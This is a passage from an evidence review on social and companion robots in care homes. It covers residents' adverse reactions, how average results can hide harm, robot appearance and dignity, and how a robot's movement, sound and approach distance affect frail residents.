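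These ratings came from staff who knew whether their home had the robots. The analysis also treated the 63 residents as independent, although they came from only eight homes. A new manager or a change in staffing can affect everyone in a home at once, so the results are less certain than the published p-values indicate.

Only one of these five trials included a humanoid robot. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* describes the nursing-home part of this Spanish trial, by Valentí-Soler and colleagues, as two three-month phases. In one phase, 30 residents had sessions with NAO, 33 with PARO, and 38 had standard care. In the other, 42 had PARO, 36 had a real dog and 32 had standard care. Abbott and colleagues report a small improvement in apathy with PARO. Kim and Jeon report that quality of life worsened with PARO in a day-care group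 from the same trial. The people in that group did not live in a care home, and the confusion over this trial's agitation score is a good reason to check Valentí-Soler and colleagues' paper before relying on the quality-of-life finding.

### Residents who refused or became aggressive

A 2019 review by Abbott and colleagues found that reactions to robot pets varied widely. It covered 19 care-home studies, 15 of them about PARO. Seven of the 19 were randomised trials, ten used interviews or observation, and two combined both approaches. Many residents stroked the robots, talked to them and seemed less lonely. When the reviewers pooled two trials, agitation was lower with PARO (−0.32, from −0.61 to −0.04), but they found no clear effect on depression, quality of life or loneliness.

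Interviews and observations revealed reactions that the pooled scores did not. Some residents ignored PARO or touched it only when asked. One reacted to it with strong words and behaviour, and a staff member described another who became "quite aggressive" when handed it. Others grew so attached that sharing the robot made them anxious. Some residents who disliked a robot at first came to enjoy it, and some reacted differently from one day to the next, so one good session is weak evidence that the next will go well.

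Abbott and colleagues also describe a later paper in which Moyle's team looked back on their large trial and concluded that trying to involve uninterested residents can increase agitation. The team drew on videos of only five residents, so this is a warning based on individual cases, not an estimate of how often it happens. It may help explain the anger seen in weeks 1 and 5, although the trial averages can't confirm this. Agitation could increase because a resident who has shown no interest in a robot and then finds it on her lap has to object more forcefully to get rid of it.

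Dementia severity does not reliably predict who will object. In Cornwall, residents who used the robot pets had much more severe dementia than those who did not, averaging 33 versus 15 on a scale from 0 to 54. But an analysis of the Australian trial linked better responses to higher cognitive ability and less agitation. The trials differed in how residents were offered the robots. Staff in Cornwall did not keep offering the pets to people who seemed uninterested, while a research assistant in Australia brought the robot seal three times a week.

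### How an average can hide harm

Imagine a home in which 20 residents spend two months with a robot. Sixteen improve by 5 points on a distress scale and four get worse by 10. The average change is:

(16 × 5 − 4 × 10) ÷ 20 = (80 − 40) ÷ 20 = 2 points better

If a similar group without the robot did not change, the trial would show an average benefit of 2 points, even though a fifth of the residents got worse by twice as much as the others improved. The average would be the same in a home where all 20 residents improved by 2 points.

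The two homes would differ in their standard deviation, which measures how widely results are spread around the average. It would be about 6 points in the first home and zero in the second. Papers usually report this figure, but readers tend to skip it. In the Cornwall homes with robot pets, the average improvement was 9.6 points and the standard deviation was 14.1. If the changes had followed a bell curve, about a quarter of these residents would have got worse. The real scores did not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to how many residents could have got worse even though the average improved.

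The robots can't be blamed for every decline either, because the same rough calculation suggests that about 60% of residents in the homes without robot pets also got worse, as people with dementia often do. A fair test sets a threshold in advance, such as 5 points, and compares how many residents worsen by at least that much with and without the robot. Even then, a score that covers two weeks can miss a brief episode like the five minutes of terror in Ruth's invented case.

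### Refusals, withdrawals and reported harm

An adverse event is any harm that occurs during a study, whether or not the robot caused it. To count adverse events properly, researchers have to define them beforehand, look for them in every group and report the total, even if it is zero. Otherwise, a study may report no harm only because the researchers didn't check for it.

The large reviews are little help in estimating how often residents react badly. Kim and Jeon planned to collect data on adverse events and dropouts from every trial, but they reported no totals for either. Abbott and colleagues also set out to study adverse events, but none of their pooled results covers them. The individual trials provide a few counts, but most of these combine residents who disliked the robot with those who had other reasons for not taking part.

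| Trial and group | Count | Share | What it includes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Moyle and colleagues, PARO homes | 13 of 157 | 8% | Refused or unavailable before sessions began |
| Moyle and colleagues, switched-off seal homes | 14 of 156 | 9% | Refused or unavailable before sessions began |
| Moyle and colleagues, usual-care homes | 5 of 146 | 3% | Refused or unavailable before the study period began |
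| Moyle and colleagues, PARO group | 4 of 138 | 3% | Left during the ten weeks: three died and one moved |
| Bradwell and colleagues, all homes | 22 of 81 | 27% | Never interacted with a robot pet |
| Bradwell and colleagues, residents who interacted | 1 of 54 | 2% | Staff judged the overall effect negative |
| Inoue and colleagues, before the trial | 6 of 98 | 6% | Did not meet the entry criteria |
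| Inoue and colleagues, during the trial | 7 of 92 | 8% | Stopped taking part |

In the Australian trial, the refusals in the first two rows are weak evidence of how residents react to PARO, because they came before the sessions and include people who were unavailable. Nobody in the PARO group is listed as leaving because of the robot, but residents in that group had an average of 25.8 of their 30 planned sessions, so they missed about one in seven. The research assistants asked for verbal agreement each time, and some of the missed sessions were presumably refusals. Someone who refused the seal once a week for ten weeks would still count as completing the trial. Residents offered the switched-off seal missed slightly more sessions, an average of 5.9 out of 30, so the robot's movement probably did not put many people off attending.

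The Cornwall trial assessed harm more directly. After eight months, one staff member in each home judged whether the robots had affected each participating resident positively, negatively or not at all. Only one judgement was negative, which is reassuring, but staff were recalling eight months of events and could not have seen every interaction. The lack of any interaction for 22 residents is harder to interpret, since some may have refused the robots while others never had the chance. Seven of the 22 had died by the four-month assessment, and some homes restricted sharing during the pandemic. If a resident pushed the cat away once and was never offered it again, staff might have recorded "no interaction" instead of a negative effect.

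Staff diaries and interviews from the same trial included 11 comments about dislike, 12 about jealousy or possessiveness, and four about the pets being infantilising. These figures count comments rather than residents, so they can't be turned into rates, but they do show more friction than a single negative judgement suggests.

In the Cornwall trial, 15 of 41 participants died in the homes with robot pets, compared with 5 of 42 in the other homes. The trial ran from January to May 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading through British care homes, and 11 of the 15 deaths were in two nursing homes. Staff told the researchers things that suggested the deaths were unrelated to the robots, but sharing a furry object during an outbreak is a plausible infection risk. The analysis also left out residents who died. If they were the sickest, the robot-pet group lost more people whose symptoms were likely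 to worsen, which would exaggerate the benefit the trial found.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared hour-long PARO sessions once and three times a week in six group homes for people with dementia. The Japanese trial reported no harm or unintended effects among the 92 people who took part. But the researchers had asked staff beforehand whether anyone disliked animals or plush toys, and they excluded people who showed an aversion to PARO when they first met it. This was a sensible way to protect residents, but it means the trial can't show how often an unselected group would react badly. Aversion may account for some of the six people who did not meet the entry criteria. The paper gives no reasons for the seven who stopped, and describes no procedure for looking for harm.

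The other trials have less detailed counts. The Norwegian trial had 60 residents, and its analysis included 53, of whom 27 were in the PARO group. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a 2019 review, describes a trial that also lost seven participants, six who died and one in the robot group who withdrew. If this is the same trial, 1 in 30 residents in the PARO group withdrew.

Two higher figures come from earlier research cited by Bradwell and colleagues. In a study of people living at home, participants rejected 4 of 12 robot cats. Another study put the acceptability of PARO at 50%, but it relied on interviews and journals from three recreational therapists, so the figure is better read as their impression than as a count of residents. People can also reject a robot without being distressed or harmed by it.

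### When nobody seems to have been harmed

If a home tries a robot with 30 residents and sees no bad reactions, the true rate could still be about 10%. Under the rule of three, when an event does not occur in n people, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 divided by n.

The rule comes from asking how high the true rate could be before seeing no cases would become surprising. If each resident has a probability p of reacting badly, the chance that none of n residents does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

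(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 30 residents, the exact upper limit is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%. In a home with 60 residents, 10% would be about six people. The limit falls to roughly 5% after 60 residents without a bad reaction, and to 1% after 300. For the 92 people in the Japanese trial, it is about 3%, but this applies only to residents who have already shown no aversion to PARO.

An estimate based on one bad reaction is similarly uncertain. The Cornwall figure of 1 in 54 is just under 2%, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 10%.

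The rule also assumes that someone would notice every bad reaction. If staff notice only half of them, the upper limit doubles, so seeing no harm in 30 residents is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. Staff can learn a good deal about five residents from thirty calm sessions with them, but the sample is still only five people. The rule of three is too rough for so small a group, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%.

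## Choosing a robot's appearance

A robot's appearance alone can upset a resident. The robot may look eerie, or so much like a toy that being offered it feels humiliating. A more lifelike robot pet looks less like a toy but is easier to mistake for a living animal.

### Are nearly human robots eerie to older people?

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human but slightly wrong. Liking then drops sharply and turns into unease, and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori named this dip the uncanny valley and thought that movement would deepen it. If he was right, a plainly plastic robot such as NAO should cause little eeriness. An android with silicone skin and a face modelled on a real person's would be riskier.

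*Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* (2025), a review of 49 studies of older adults, lists the uncanny valley among seven kinds of fear, alongside worries about privacy, reliability and dependence. The reviewers selected studies that dealt with fear or other negative reactions, so the list can't show how common eeriness is. They suggest that people over 85 may react differently from those aged 65 to 74, partly because they have less experience with technology and different health needs. Findings from younger pensioners may therefore not apply to care homes.

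Carros, Bürvenich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that uncanny after all*, tested the idea with real androids instead of pictures. Fifteen adults aged 62 to 81, nine in Germany and six in Japan, each talked with a seated female android in a university room furnished as a living room. None had cognitive impairment. Four German professionals also took part, including the head of a hospice and a former care-home manager. The androids could smile, frown, nod and lean forward, but could not move their arms or legs.

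None of the participants called the android creepy. In Germany, 11 people rated how uncanny, scary and uncomfortable it felt, and all three averages were 1.09 out of 5. On each question, ten people must have chosen the lowest rating and one the next lowest, given the published spread of the scores.

The Japanese participants gave no ratings, but they expressed more unease in their interviews. One said that the expressionless face could feel a little scary, and another compared it to a cold wax figure. This seems to conflict with the review's claim that people in Japan tend to fear robots less than Westerners do, but six people who met a different android are not enough to confirm or refute it. Three also found the android's size overwhelming or intimidating, and some felt that it was looking down on them because its eyes were higher than theirs. A resident in a wheelchair could easily feel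 the same way about any tall robot, so staff should position it with its eyes no higher than the resident's.

Carros and colleagues conclude that their androids were not in the uncanny valley, perhaps because participants knew from the start that they would meet a robot. This doesn't refute Mori's hypothesis, which describes a curve and would have to be tested with several robots of differing human likeness. Most participants had also worked with robots before. A researcher chose some of the lines and movements, as in the study by Hille, Bürvenich and colleagues (2023), where older adults talked with an android that showed emotion on its face. An android that had to manage a conversation alone might seem stranger. A resident with dementia may also forget within minutes that she is talking to a machine, and would then lose any protection that knowing this gave her.

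Robots that look like animals can also disturb people. In *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, Koh, Ang and Casey (2021) found two studies in which people rejected Joy for All pets as "creepy", one in supported living and one in private homes. Care home residents have made more specific complaints. One felt the hard frame under a robot cat's fur and said it made the cat "look as if he's dead". Another said a motionless toy dog was dead.

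### Toys, and who minds them

Those two remarks come from *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), the best evidence on what residents think of different designs. The researchers took eight robots and toys to five care homes. The eight included PARO, the Joy for All cat and dog, a rubbery robot dinosaur (Pleo), a plastic robot animal (Miro) and a Furby. Twenty-six residents handled them in small groups, in three sets of 10 to 15 minutes each, and then discussed them. Staff and relatives watched, then held their own discussions.

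Residents often said that PARO, Pleo, Miro and Furby would suit children. One resident, looking at PARO, told the researchers, "You're making fools out of us, do you know that?" Another, who was with PARO and the robot dog, said people would think she was stupid if they saw her. All the outright rejections involved PARO, Pleo, Miro, Furby or a soft hedgehog, not the robot cat or dog. The cat was the favourite among residents, staff and relatives.

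Residents who mention children are not always complaining. A woman who says that her great-granddaughter would love a robot dinosaur may be thinking of a present. Bradwell and colleagues say only that toy-like robots could make residents feel infantilised, and they describe the sessions as happy and jovial. The resident who expected to look stupid was worried about other people seeing her, and she might have enjoyed the same robot in her bedroom.

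Other people's opinions also matter, because a resident can like a robot such as the PARO seal but not want to be seen as someone who needs one. *No playing around with robots* (2024), a Swiss study, draws on interviews with 23 care professionals, 17 family carers and 27 older people. They generally agreed that PARO was appealing and beneficial, but attitudes were ambivalent, and the paper criticises prejudiced views of the people who use it.

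Staff and relatives worry that residents will find the robots insulting. One relative in the five homes feared that residents would "take offence" at toy-like robots, and compared the robots to children's puzzles. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, who had first watched a short video of PARO and the Joy for All cat. Some worried that the pets would infantilise residents without cognitive difficulties. They were among the 15 participants who had never used a robot pet with residents, so they were predicting a reaction, whereas the resident who spoke of being made fools of had the robot in front of her. Their prediction may still be right, because residents who know exactly what the robot is are also the most likely to find it insulting.

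For *'That's Something for Children'*, Paluch and Müller (2022) spent three weeks with care attendants and nursing-home residents who were trying out shop-bought robot cats and dogs. People regarded the pets as living beings in some situations and as technological toys in others. Attendants did much to shape these views, only partly together with residents, so the study is better evidence of how staff present a robot than of how residents feel about it. It does suggest that a home can't settle the question of dignity just by buying the right model.

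### When a resident enjoys the toy

Adults play too, and a resident who enjoys a toy-like robot may know that it is a machine. In the five homes, residents asked what powered the robots and who had made them, and then kept stroking and naming them.

It is harder to tell what someone with advanced dementia knows. For *Playfulness and disruptions* (Felding, Teupen and colleagues, 2025), a researcher spent five months in a Danish nursing home that already owned Joy for All pets. She found them locked in offices and put away in cupboards, so she began carrying them around. A resident she calls Erik gasped and opened his eyes wide whenever the robot cat meowed, then smiled at her. He told the cat it was naughty, brushed its fur and spoke in sentences, which she had not heard him do before. She couldn't tell whether he was pretending to be shocked. Felding and colleagues argue that this kind of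 play let residents take the initiative, and even rebel a little, in a place where they were otherwise expected to keep calm.

The researcher brought the robots, joined in the games and interpreted the laughter, so she was not a neutral observer. Her account is still a good reason not to treat play as degrading in itself. If staff take the cat away because it looks undignified, they too are treating Erik like a child by deciding for him what an adult may enjoy.

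The Canadian case of the embarrassed son raised the same issue. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung and colleagues report that he talked it over with his siblings and came to respect his mother's wish to keep attending the PARO group. The paper recommends giving residents' views more weight than other people's assumptions about them. It also advises staff to present the robot as a choice, talk openly with relatives about what the resident gets from it, and involve older people in designing and introducing robots.

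That advice should also protect residents who refuse. Hung and colleagues say less about the two women who thought Lovot was for needier people than about the son. Explaining the benefits to him was reasonable because his mother was enjoying herself, but doing the same with the two women could easily turn into pressure. A resident who says a robot is for people worse off than she is has probably declined it politely, and staff can offer her something else.

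### When a resident thinks the robot is alive

Residents preferred the realistic robot cat, but everyone in those discussions had the mental capacity to consent to research, so they were among the residents least likely to mistake it for a real cat. The realism that makes a robot cat less childish may also convince someone with more advanced dementia that it is alive.

Believing that a robot pet is a real animal can be comforting. One Irish care professional described a woman with very little language who would answer when asked how the cat was feeling, though she might not answer other questions. Several interviewees talked about the robot as a real animal if the resident saw it that way, and those who had used robot pets did not report being worried about this.

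But a robot animal that seems alive also seems to need care. Another Irish resident kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat, although she could not walk safely to the kitchen alone, and grew irritated when staff stopped her. The review of low-cost robot pets describes nursing-home residents who declined a robot cat because they did not want to look after it. In a different home, a man asked for a cage and a collar and became frustrated by the responsibility. Some residents didn't realise that they had to stroke the cat to make it respond, and worried when it did not. Most of the studies behind these cases were of poor or fair quality, so they are better evidence that such worries occur than of how common they are.

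A resident may also think that the animal has died. Erik seemed very startled the first time he saw the robot cat lean back, and a member of staff came over to explain that it was not dead. (The next section deals with distress at particular sounds and movements.)

People can feel ashamed when they discover the truth, like Dora, who asked why her care worker was tricking her. The risk may be greatest for people whose understanding comes and goes, because they can believe the cat is real one day and feel foolish about it the next. Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), writing about the same Danish home, describe even faster changes, with people switching from seeing a robot pet as a machine to seeing it as a living animal within seconds. A note in the care plan that a resident "knows it is a robot" may therefore be true only some of the time.

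Iversen, Persson and Thunman interviewed and observed Swedish care workers and found that when a resident mistakes a robot pet for a real animal, they mainly tell the truth, stay vague or lie. Koh, Ang and Casey recommend introducing the pet as a robot and not calling it a real animal. One of the Irish care professionals agreed, because a resident who never saw the pet eat or drink might start to worry about it. But correcting a resident repeatedly can spoil something she enjoys, or embarrass her each time.

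A workable compromise is for staff to introduce the robot truthfully, answer truthfully if the resident asks, and otherwise respond to what is troubling her. If she worries that a robot cat is hungry, for example, staff can say "He doesn't need any milk", which is true whether or not she thinks the cat is alive. They should avoid inventing a vet's appointment or a hungry kitten, since such lies give her more to feel tricked about later. If the worry keeps coming back, a robot that looks less alive may suit her better, or she may be better off without one.

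### Comparing animal, humanoid and mechanical robots

No form is safe for everyone, and the evidence is much better for animals than for anything else.

| Form | Who may dislike it | Likely reasons | Evidence from care-home residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic cat or dog | People who fear or dislike the animal, or don't want a pet to care for | Resembles the real animal; feels hard under the fur | Residents' remarks and staff reports |
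| Seal, dinosaur or other unfamiliar animal | People who want a familiar pet, or who are sensitive about toys | Looks childish or out of place; PARO is heavy | Residents' remarks |
| Humanoid robot | People uneasy about a lifelike face or a tall figure | Stiff expression; eyes above their own | Little; the android studies took place elsewhere |
| Plainly mechanical robot | People who want something to stroke or hold | Hard, cold surface | Almost none |

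The argument for modelling PARO on a seal was that few people have lived with one, so the robot would disappoint fewer expectations. But one resident said "I hate the sea" and thought of people skinning seals for coats, and another also mentioned skinning. In an earlier comparison that Koh and colleagues cite, roboticists favoured PARO, but none of the older people chose it. A robot modelled on a familiar animal can also frighten residents. Paul, the Swedish resident who was frightened by a robot cat, easily recognised that it was meant to be a cat.

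Feel and weight can matter as much as the choice of animal. Residents, relatives and staff in the five homes all preferred soft fur, and they most often wanted designers to avoid plastic. Residents complained that they couldn't cuddle plastic, and one expected it to be cold. Several found PARO too big or heavy. But one resident who thought a seal didn't belong in a home still liked PARO best because it was so soft, and some people who disliked Pleo's rubber skin came to like the robot because it was lively. A home that rules out a robot because of one feature may therefore reject one that a particular resident would like.

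Small humanoid robots such as NAO and Pepper may not look human enough to trigger the uncanny valley effect. Their size may make them seem childish, though what they say probably matters more than how they look.

Residents are probably least likely to mistake a plainly mechanical robot for something alive or to see it as a nursery toy, but hardly anyone has tested this with them. *Should social robots for elderly care resemble cute animals* compared pictures of the robot dog AIBO, an industrial-looking robot dog called Spot and a humanoid called Zora. Its 200 participants had an average age of 46, and only 2% received care themselves. Pictures also can't show how heavy a robot is, how it feels to touch or what it is like when it comes towards you. In a 2008 study that Bradwell and colleagues describe, researchers gave a robotic vacuum cleaner eyes, ears, a tail and spotty fur. Neither its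 looks nor its dog-like behaviour changed how frustrated or excited people said they felt, but the participants were members of the general public.

Some designers would avoid the choice between animal and machine. Paluch and Müller discuss an approach called "otherware", which treats a robot as neither a living being nor just a technical object. Lovot, with its invented shape, arguably comes close, but the two Canadian women still thought the robot was for somebody else.

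### Predicting a reaction before the first meeting

Staff can often spot a poor match by asking about the resident's life. The Irish care professionals and managers all thought that a robot pet should suit the person's history and the kinds of animals they liked. Asking about cats might have prevented Paul's fright. Homes can also ask staff beforehand which residents dislike animals or plush toys, as in the Japanese group-home trial.

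Useful questions for the resident, and for someone who has known them a long time, include:

- Which animals have you lived with, and were there any you disliked or feared?
- Has an animal ever bitten you, or did you lose a pet that you still grieve for?
- Would you enjoy having an animal to look after, or would it feel like a chore?
- How do you feel about soft toys, dolls and gadgets?
- Would you rather try something like this alone or with other people around?

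It helps to ask relatives about a resident's past before asking whether they approve of a robot. The embarrassed son could probably have said which animals his mother liked, but his discomfort might not have matched hers. Residents who like real animals may still not respond to a robot. One Irish manager was sure that a robot would have meant nothing to a man who had connected only with a wild cat he fed.

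Residents who can't answer questions about themselves may still be able to choose between pictures. Staff can lay out photographs of a cat, a seal, a humanoid robot and something unrelated, such as a plant. The unrelated picture gives residents a way to please the person asking without choosing a robot. Staff can test weight and feel separately by offering a cushion about as heavy as the robot and a piece of fur like the robot's. If the cushion hurts or the resident pushes the fur away, staff shouldn't put a robot pet on her lap.

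Some residents show interest in a robot while watching others use it. In one Canadian home, staff invited only English speakers to sessions with PARO. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old who spoke Mandarin, sat nearby and smiled as the others played with it. When a researcher finally invited her to pet the seal, she hugged and kissed it and told it about her white cat.

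## Setting its movement and sound

A resident who likes a robot while it is still may be frightened when it moves or makes a noise. Staff can often adjust the robot's movement and sound, but most adjustments make it less useful in some way.

### Why movement and noise cause alarm

A sudden noise or movement can make anyone flinch before they know what caused it, even if they know the robot is a machine. Most people settle as soon as they recognise the sound, but a resident with dementia may not recognise it and may stay frightened. How abruptly a sound begins matters as well as how loud it is, so a meow from a robot cat that has been silent can startle someone more than the steady hum of a larger machine.

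Residents find it harder to prepare for a robot they do not see coming. Many have poor hearing or have lost some side vision, and a stiff neck makes it hard to look round. A robot on quiet wheels may be next to a resident's chair before she notices it.

She may also be unable to get away. A visitor can step aside, but a wheelchair user may have to release the brakes, back up and turn. If the robot stops in front of her footrests with a table behind her, she is stuck. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes corridors and rooms full of walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands, which leave even less space for people and robots to pass.

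People also become uneasy when they can't tell what a robot will do next. In a pilot for *Look Further* (2026), ten people of mixed ages met a robot in a straight corridor. When it kept to one side at a steady speed, some worried that it might suddenly change course. They preferred it to start in the middle and move aside, if it did so early enough. They felt less safe when it moved aside abruptly at a distance of 2 or 4 metres. Six metres was still uncomfortably close, and some found 10 metres confusing. The researchers settled on 8 metres, but a care home with short corridors and blind corners may not have that much space.

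### Sounds and movements that people misread

In their review of low-cost robot pets, Koh and colleagues describe people with dementia who became distressed when a Joy for All pet was working normally. One person heard the robot cat meow and became anxious about its wellbeing, so the family switched it off. Others saw it roll over and thought it was falling. Both reports come from a study of six people in private homes. In a nursing home, a robot pet's sounds disturbed someone with dementia and active psychosis, which can involve hallucinations or delusions.

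Care-home residents have misread robot cats in similar ways. The Swedish woman worried about the meowing, and Erik was startled when the cat leaned back. The psychosis case is harder to assess because Koh and colleagues rated the article poor quality, and one of its authors told them the study was unstructured. The case is still a good reason to try a robot pet without sound first if a resident has hallucinations or delusions.

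The review also mentions people in a nursing home and in supported living who became agitated with the robot pets or tried to harm them. Staff blamed one reaction on a recent change in medication. The review does not report whether the pets moved or made a sound before the reactions.

There is less evidence on whether PARO's cries overstimulate residents. Koh and colleagues mention only in passing that another robot pet's sounds disturbed users in earlier studies. The large Australian trial can't show whether the cries caused the anger seen with PARO, because the switched-off seal used for comparison neither moved nor made sounds.

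### Speed, direction and stopping distance

Researchers usually test a robot's approach by giving volunteers a button to stop it when it comes too close. Mertens, Brandl and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, tested 30 adults aged 20 to 75 with a service robot 1.45 metres tall. They tested each person standing, sitting and lying down.

People let the robot come closer when it moved more slowly. At a constant 0.25 metres per second, they stopped it at an average distance of 0.82 metres. They let it come closer still, to an average of 0.71 metres, when it started at 0.75 metres per second and slowed in steps to 0.25. Twenty-six of the 30 participants preferred a robot that slowed down as it approached.

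People let the robot come closest when they were seated, and kept it farther away when they were standing or lying down. A distance that suits a resident in her armchair may therefore be too short when she is in bed. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* reports another experiment, in which sitting or standing made no difference to the distance people preferred.

Mertens and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but only seven of their participants were 60 or older. Their correction for reaction time is puzzling. The robot keeps moving while a person reacts, so by the time they press the button, it is closer than they wanted it to come. The distance it covers in that time should be added to the measured distance, but they describe subtracting it. At the robot's top speed, this distance is about 23 centimetres for a 75-year-old woman and 15 for a 20-year-old woman.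 If the description is accurate, the published distances are too short, particularly for older people, and the error could have hidden an effect of age.

For *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a TV remote control to seated volunteers aged 21 to 58. 80% liked the approach from the front least, although the researchers had expected people to feel safest with the robot coming towards them in full view. In the smaller of the two trials, 8 of 15 people said the robot stopped too close when it came from the front, and nobody said this when it came from the left or right.

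*Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* also found that people wanted more distance from a robot approaching from the front than from behind. This doesn't make it safe to approach a resident from behind, because people can't easily judge how far away something is when they can't see it. The robot should probably approach at an angle from the front, on the side where the resident sees and hears better, and stop where she can still get past it.

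A humanoid robot should also keep its arms down. For *CALM* (2026), Gao, Zhu and Zhuang had a 1.18-metre humanoid walk towards 41 seated adults with an average age of 25. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were stretched fully forward than when its arms were by its sides. Gao and colleagues estimate that the robot would have to stop 0.88 to 1.47 metres away, depending on its arm position, for 80% of such people not to intervene. The size of the room affected how comfortable people felt but made no detectable difference to where they stopped the robot, so a person may feel uneasy without stopping it any sooner.

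Most of the evidence on speed favours slower robots. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of robot navigation, cites an experiment in which people were most comfortable at about 0.25 to 0.4 metres per second and uncomfortable above 1 metre per second. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians felt less comfortable with faster robots and wanted more room to pass them. But the navigation review also describes a study in which people trusted a robot more at 1 metre per second than at 0.4.

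The volunteers in these experiments knew that the robot was coming, many had a button that would stop it, and they could probably have stood up and walked away. Residents may not know that a robot is coming, and may be unable to stop it or move away. They probably also prefer a slower robot that brakes early, but the exact distances may not apply to them. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues found people comfortable with a robot stopping half a metre away, the closest distance they tried. A robot that close to a wheelchair user's body could be touching her footrests.

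Older people may not show their discomfort clearly. In *Assistive Robots for Home Healthcare*, researchers filmed older adults as a robot delivered water and made video calls. They turned towards it and followed its movements while it was still some way off. As it came nearer, they showed fewer visible reactions, until it was very close. Staff shouldn't assume that a resident is comfortable just because she has stopped reacting.

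### How much warning a resident gets

A robot's speed and stopping distance determine how long a resident has to prepare:

warning time = (distance when she notices it − distance when it stops) ÷ speed

If a resident first sees the robot 3 metres away and it stops 1.2 metres from her, it travels 1.8 metres. That takes 2.6 seconds at 0.7 metres per second and 7.2 seconds at 0.25. In that time, she has to recognise the robot, decide whether she wants it near her, and get someone to stop it if she doesn't.

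| Robot's speed | Warning if noticed at 3 m | Warning if noticed at 1.5 m | Time to travel a 30 m corridor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 m/s | 7.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 0.4 m/s | 4.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 0.7 m/s | 2.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 43 seconds |

Slowing the robot down helps little if it comes round a corner 1.5 metres from someone's chair. Staff can help more by choosing a route where residents can see the robot coming, or by walking ahead and telling them it is on its way. A slow robot also spends longer in the corridor, where people with walking frames have to get round it.

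### Robots that drive around care facilities

Some of the most detailed field evidence comes from a care hospital in Vienna where about 350 people live permanently, many with dementia or several serious illnesses. In *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*, Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues (2017) studied a SCITOS robot that drove itself around the busy ground-floor corridors for 15 days. The robot was 1.75 metres tall and weighed 75 kilograms, with a cone-shaped body and large blue eyes that blinked.

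Interviews with ten staff suggested that the robot frightened people when it appeared suddenly. Staff were unsure whether the robot had detected them and would move out of their way. In a questionnaire, 25 of 45 respondents did not consider its behaviour predictable, although 63% of those who answered another question felt safe when they met it in a corridor.

The study can't show how often the robot frightened residents. Many residents could not have answered a questionnaire reliably, so the researchers instead observed people with the robot for 12 hours. They observed only its lobby sessions, when it greeted people and offered information, and not its time in the corridors, where it was more likely to surprise someone.

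*The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes later work at the same hospital, where the robot guided visitors and joined walking groups. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) draws on a month of walking-group sessions to explain why a robot that avoids collisions can still seem threatening. It may drive very close to people or cut across their path. A robot programmed to stop whenever it is unsure may instead block the way for a long time, or keep starting and stopping as people move around it. People in wheelchairs may also be harder for the robot to detect.

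Lovot is a 4.2-kilogram robot that drives itself up to people. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (Haba, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it in two facilities in Noto, Japan, which was hit by an earthquake and torrential rain in 2024. The robot spent two fortnights around the staff stations of each unit, and 49 staff rated its safety from 1 to 5. Across all units, the median rating for feeling unsafe was 1 in the first fortnight and 2 in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant.

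The median rating for collisions was 3 in both fortnights in the short-stay unit, where 12 of the staff worked. Nobody reported an adverse event caused by the robot. Both findings can be true, because a care worker may not report a harmless bump, but the same bump could unbalance a resident with a walking frame. The study did not ask residents for ratings, so it can't show that they felt safe around the robot. Haba and colleagues call for better rules on where the robot operates, especially in staff areas that frail older people may enter.

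### What staff can change and what it costs

Some robots offer few settings. Joy for All pets, for example, can't be programmed, so staff can do little more than mute them or switch them off. For more complex robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend controls that care workers can use without specialist help, including an adjustable approach distance and a clear way to pause or reset the robot's behaviour. A home should ask to see these controls before buying.

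**Volume.** Staff shouldn't set the volume by what sounds right to them. In Vienna, 87% of the staff who answered were satisfied with the robot's volume, but older people strained to hear it and held their heads close to the robot. Turning up the volume may not solve this, because hearing loss often leaves only a small gap between sounds that are too faint and sounds that are uncomfortably loud. A louder robot is also more intrusive for everyone else in the room.

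Muting a robot pet can remove the sound that upset someone, as it did for the Swedish resident. But sounds also encourage people to interact with the pet, and a resident with poor sight may rely on them to know that it has responded. Music can also encourage people to join in. In the Viennese walking group, residents sang, clapped and danced to the robot's music, and it helped a woman who had lost her speech feel more part of the group.

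**Movement.** Switching a robot pet off also stops the movements that can frighten people. Judging by the Australian trial, a switched-off pet may calm residents about as well as one that is on, but they may pay it less attention.

**Speed and distance.** A slow robot can be frustrating. In the smaller trial by Dautenhahn and colleagues, 40% of people found 0.25 to 0.4 metres per second too slow, and nobody found it too fast. If the software allows, the robot can travel faster in empty areas and slow down well before reaching anyone. A longer stopping distance gives residents more space, but at 1.2 metres they may be unable to stroke the robot, take something from it or read its screen. The robot can stop at that distance first and come closer only if the resident wants it to.

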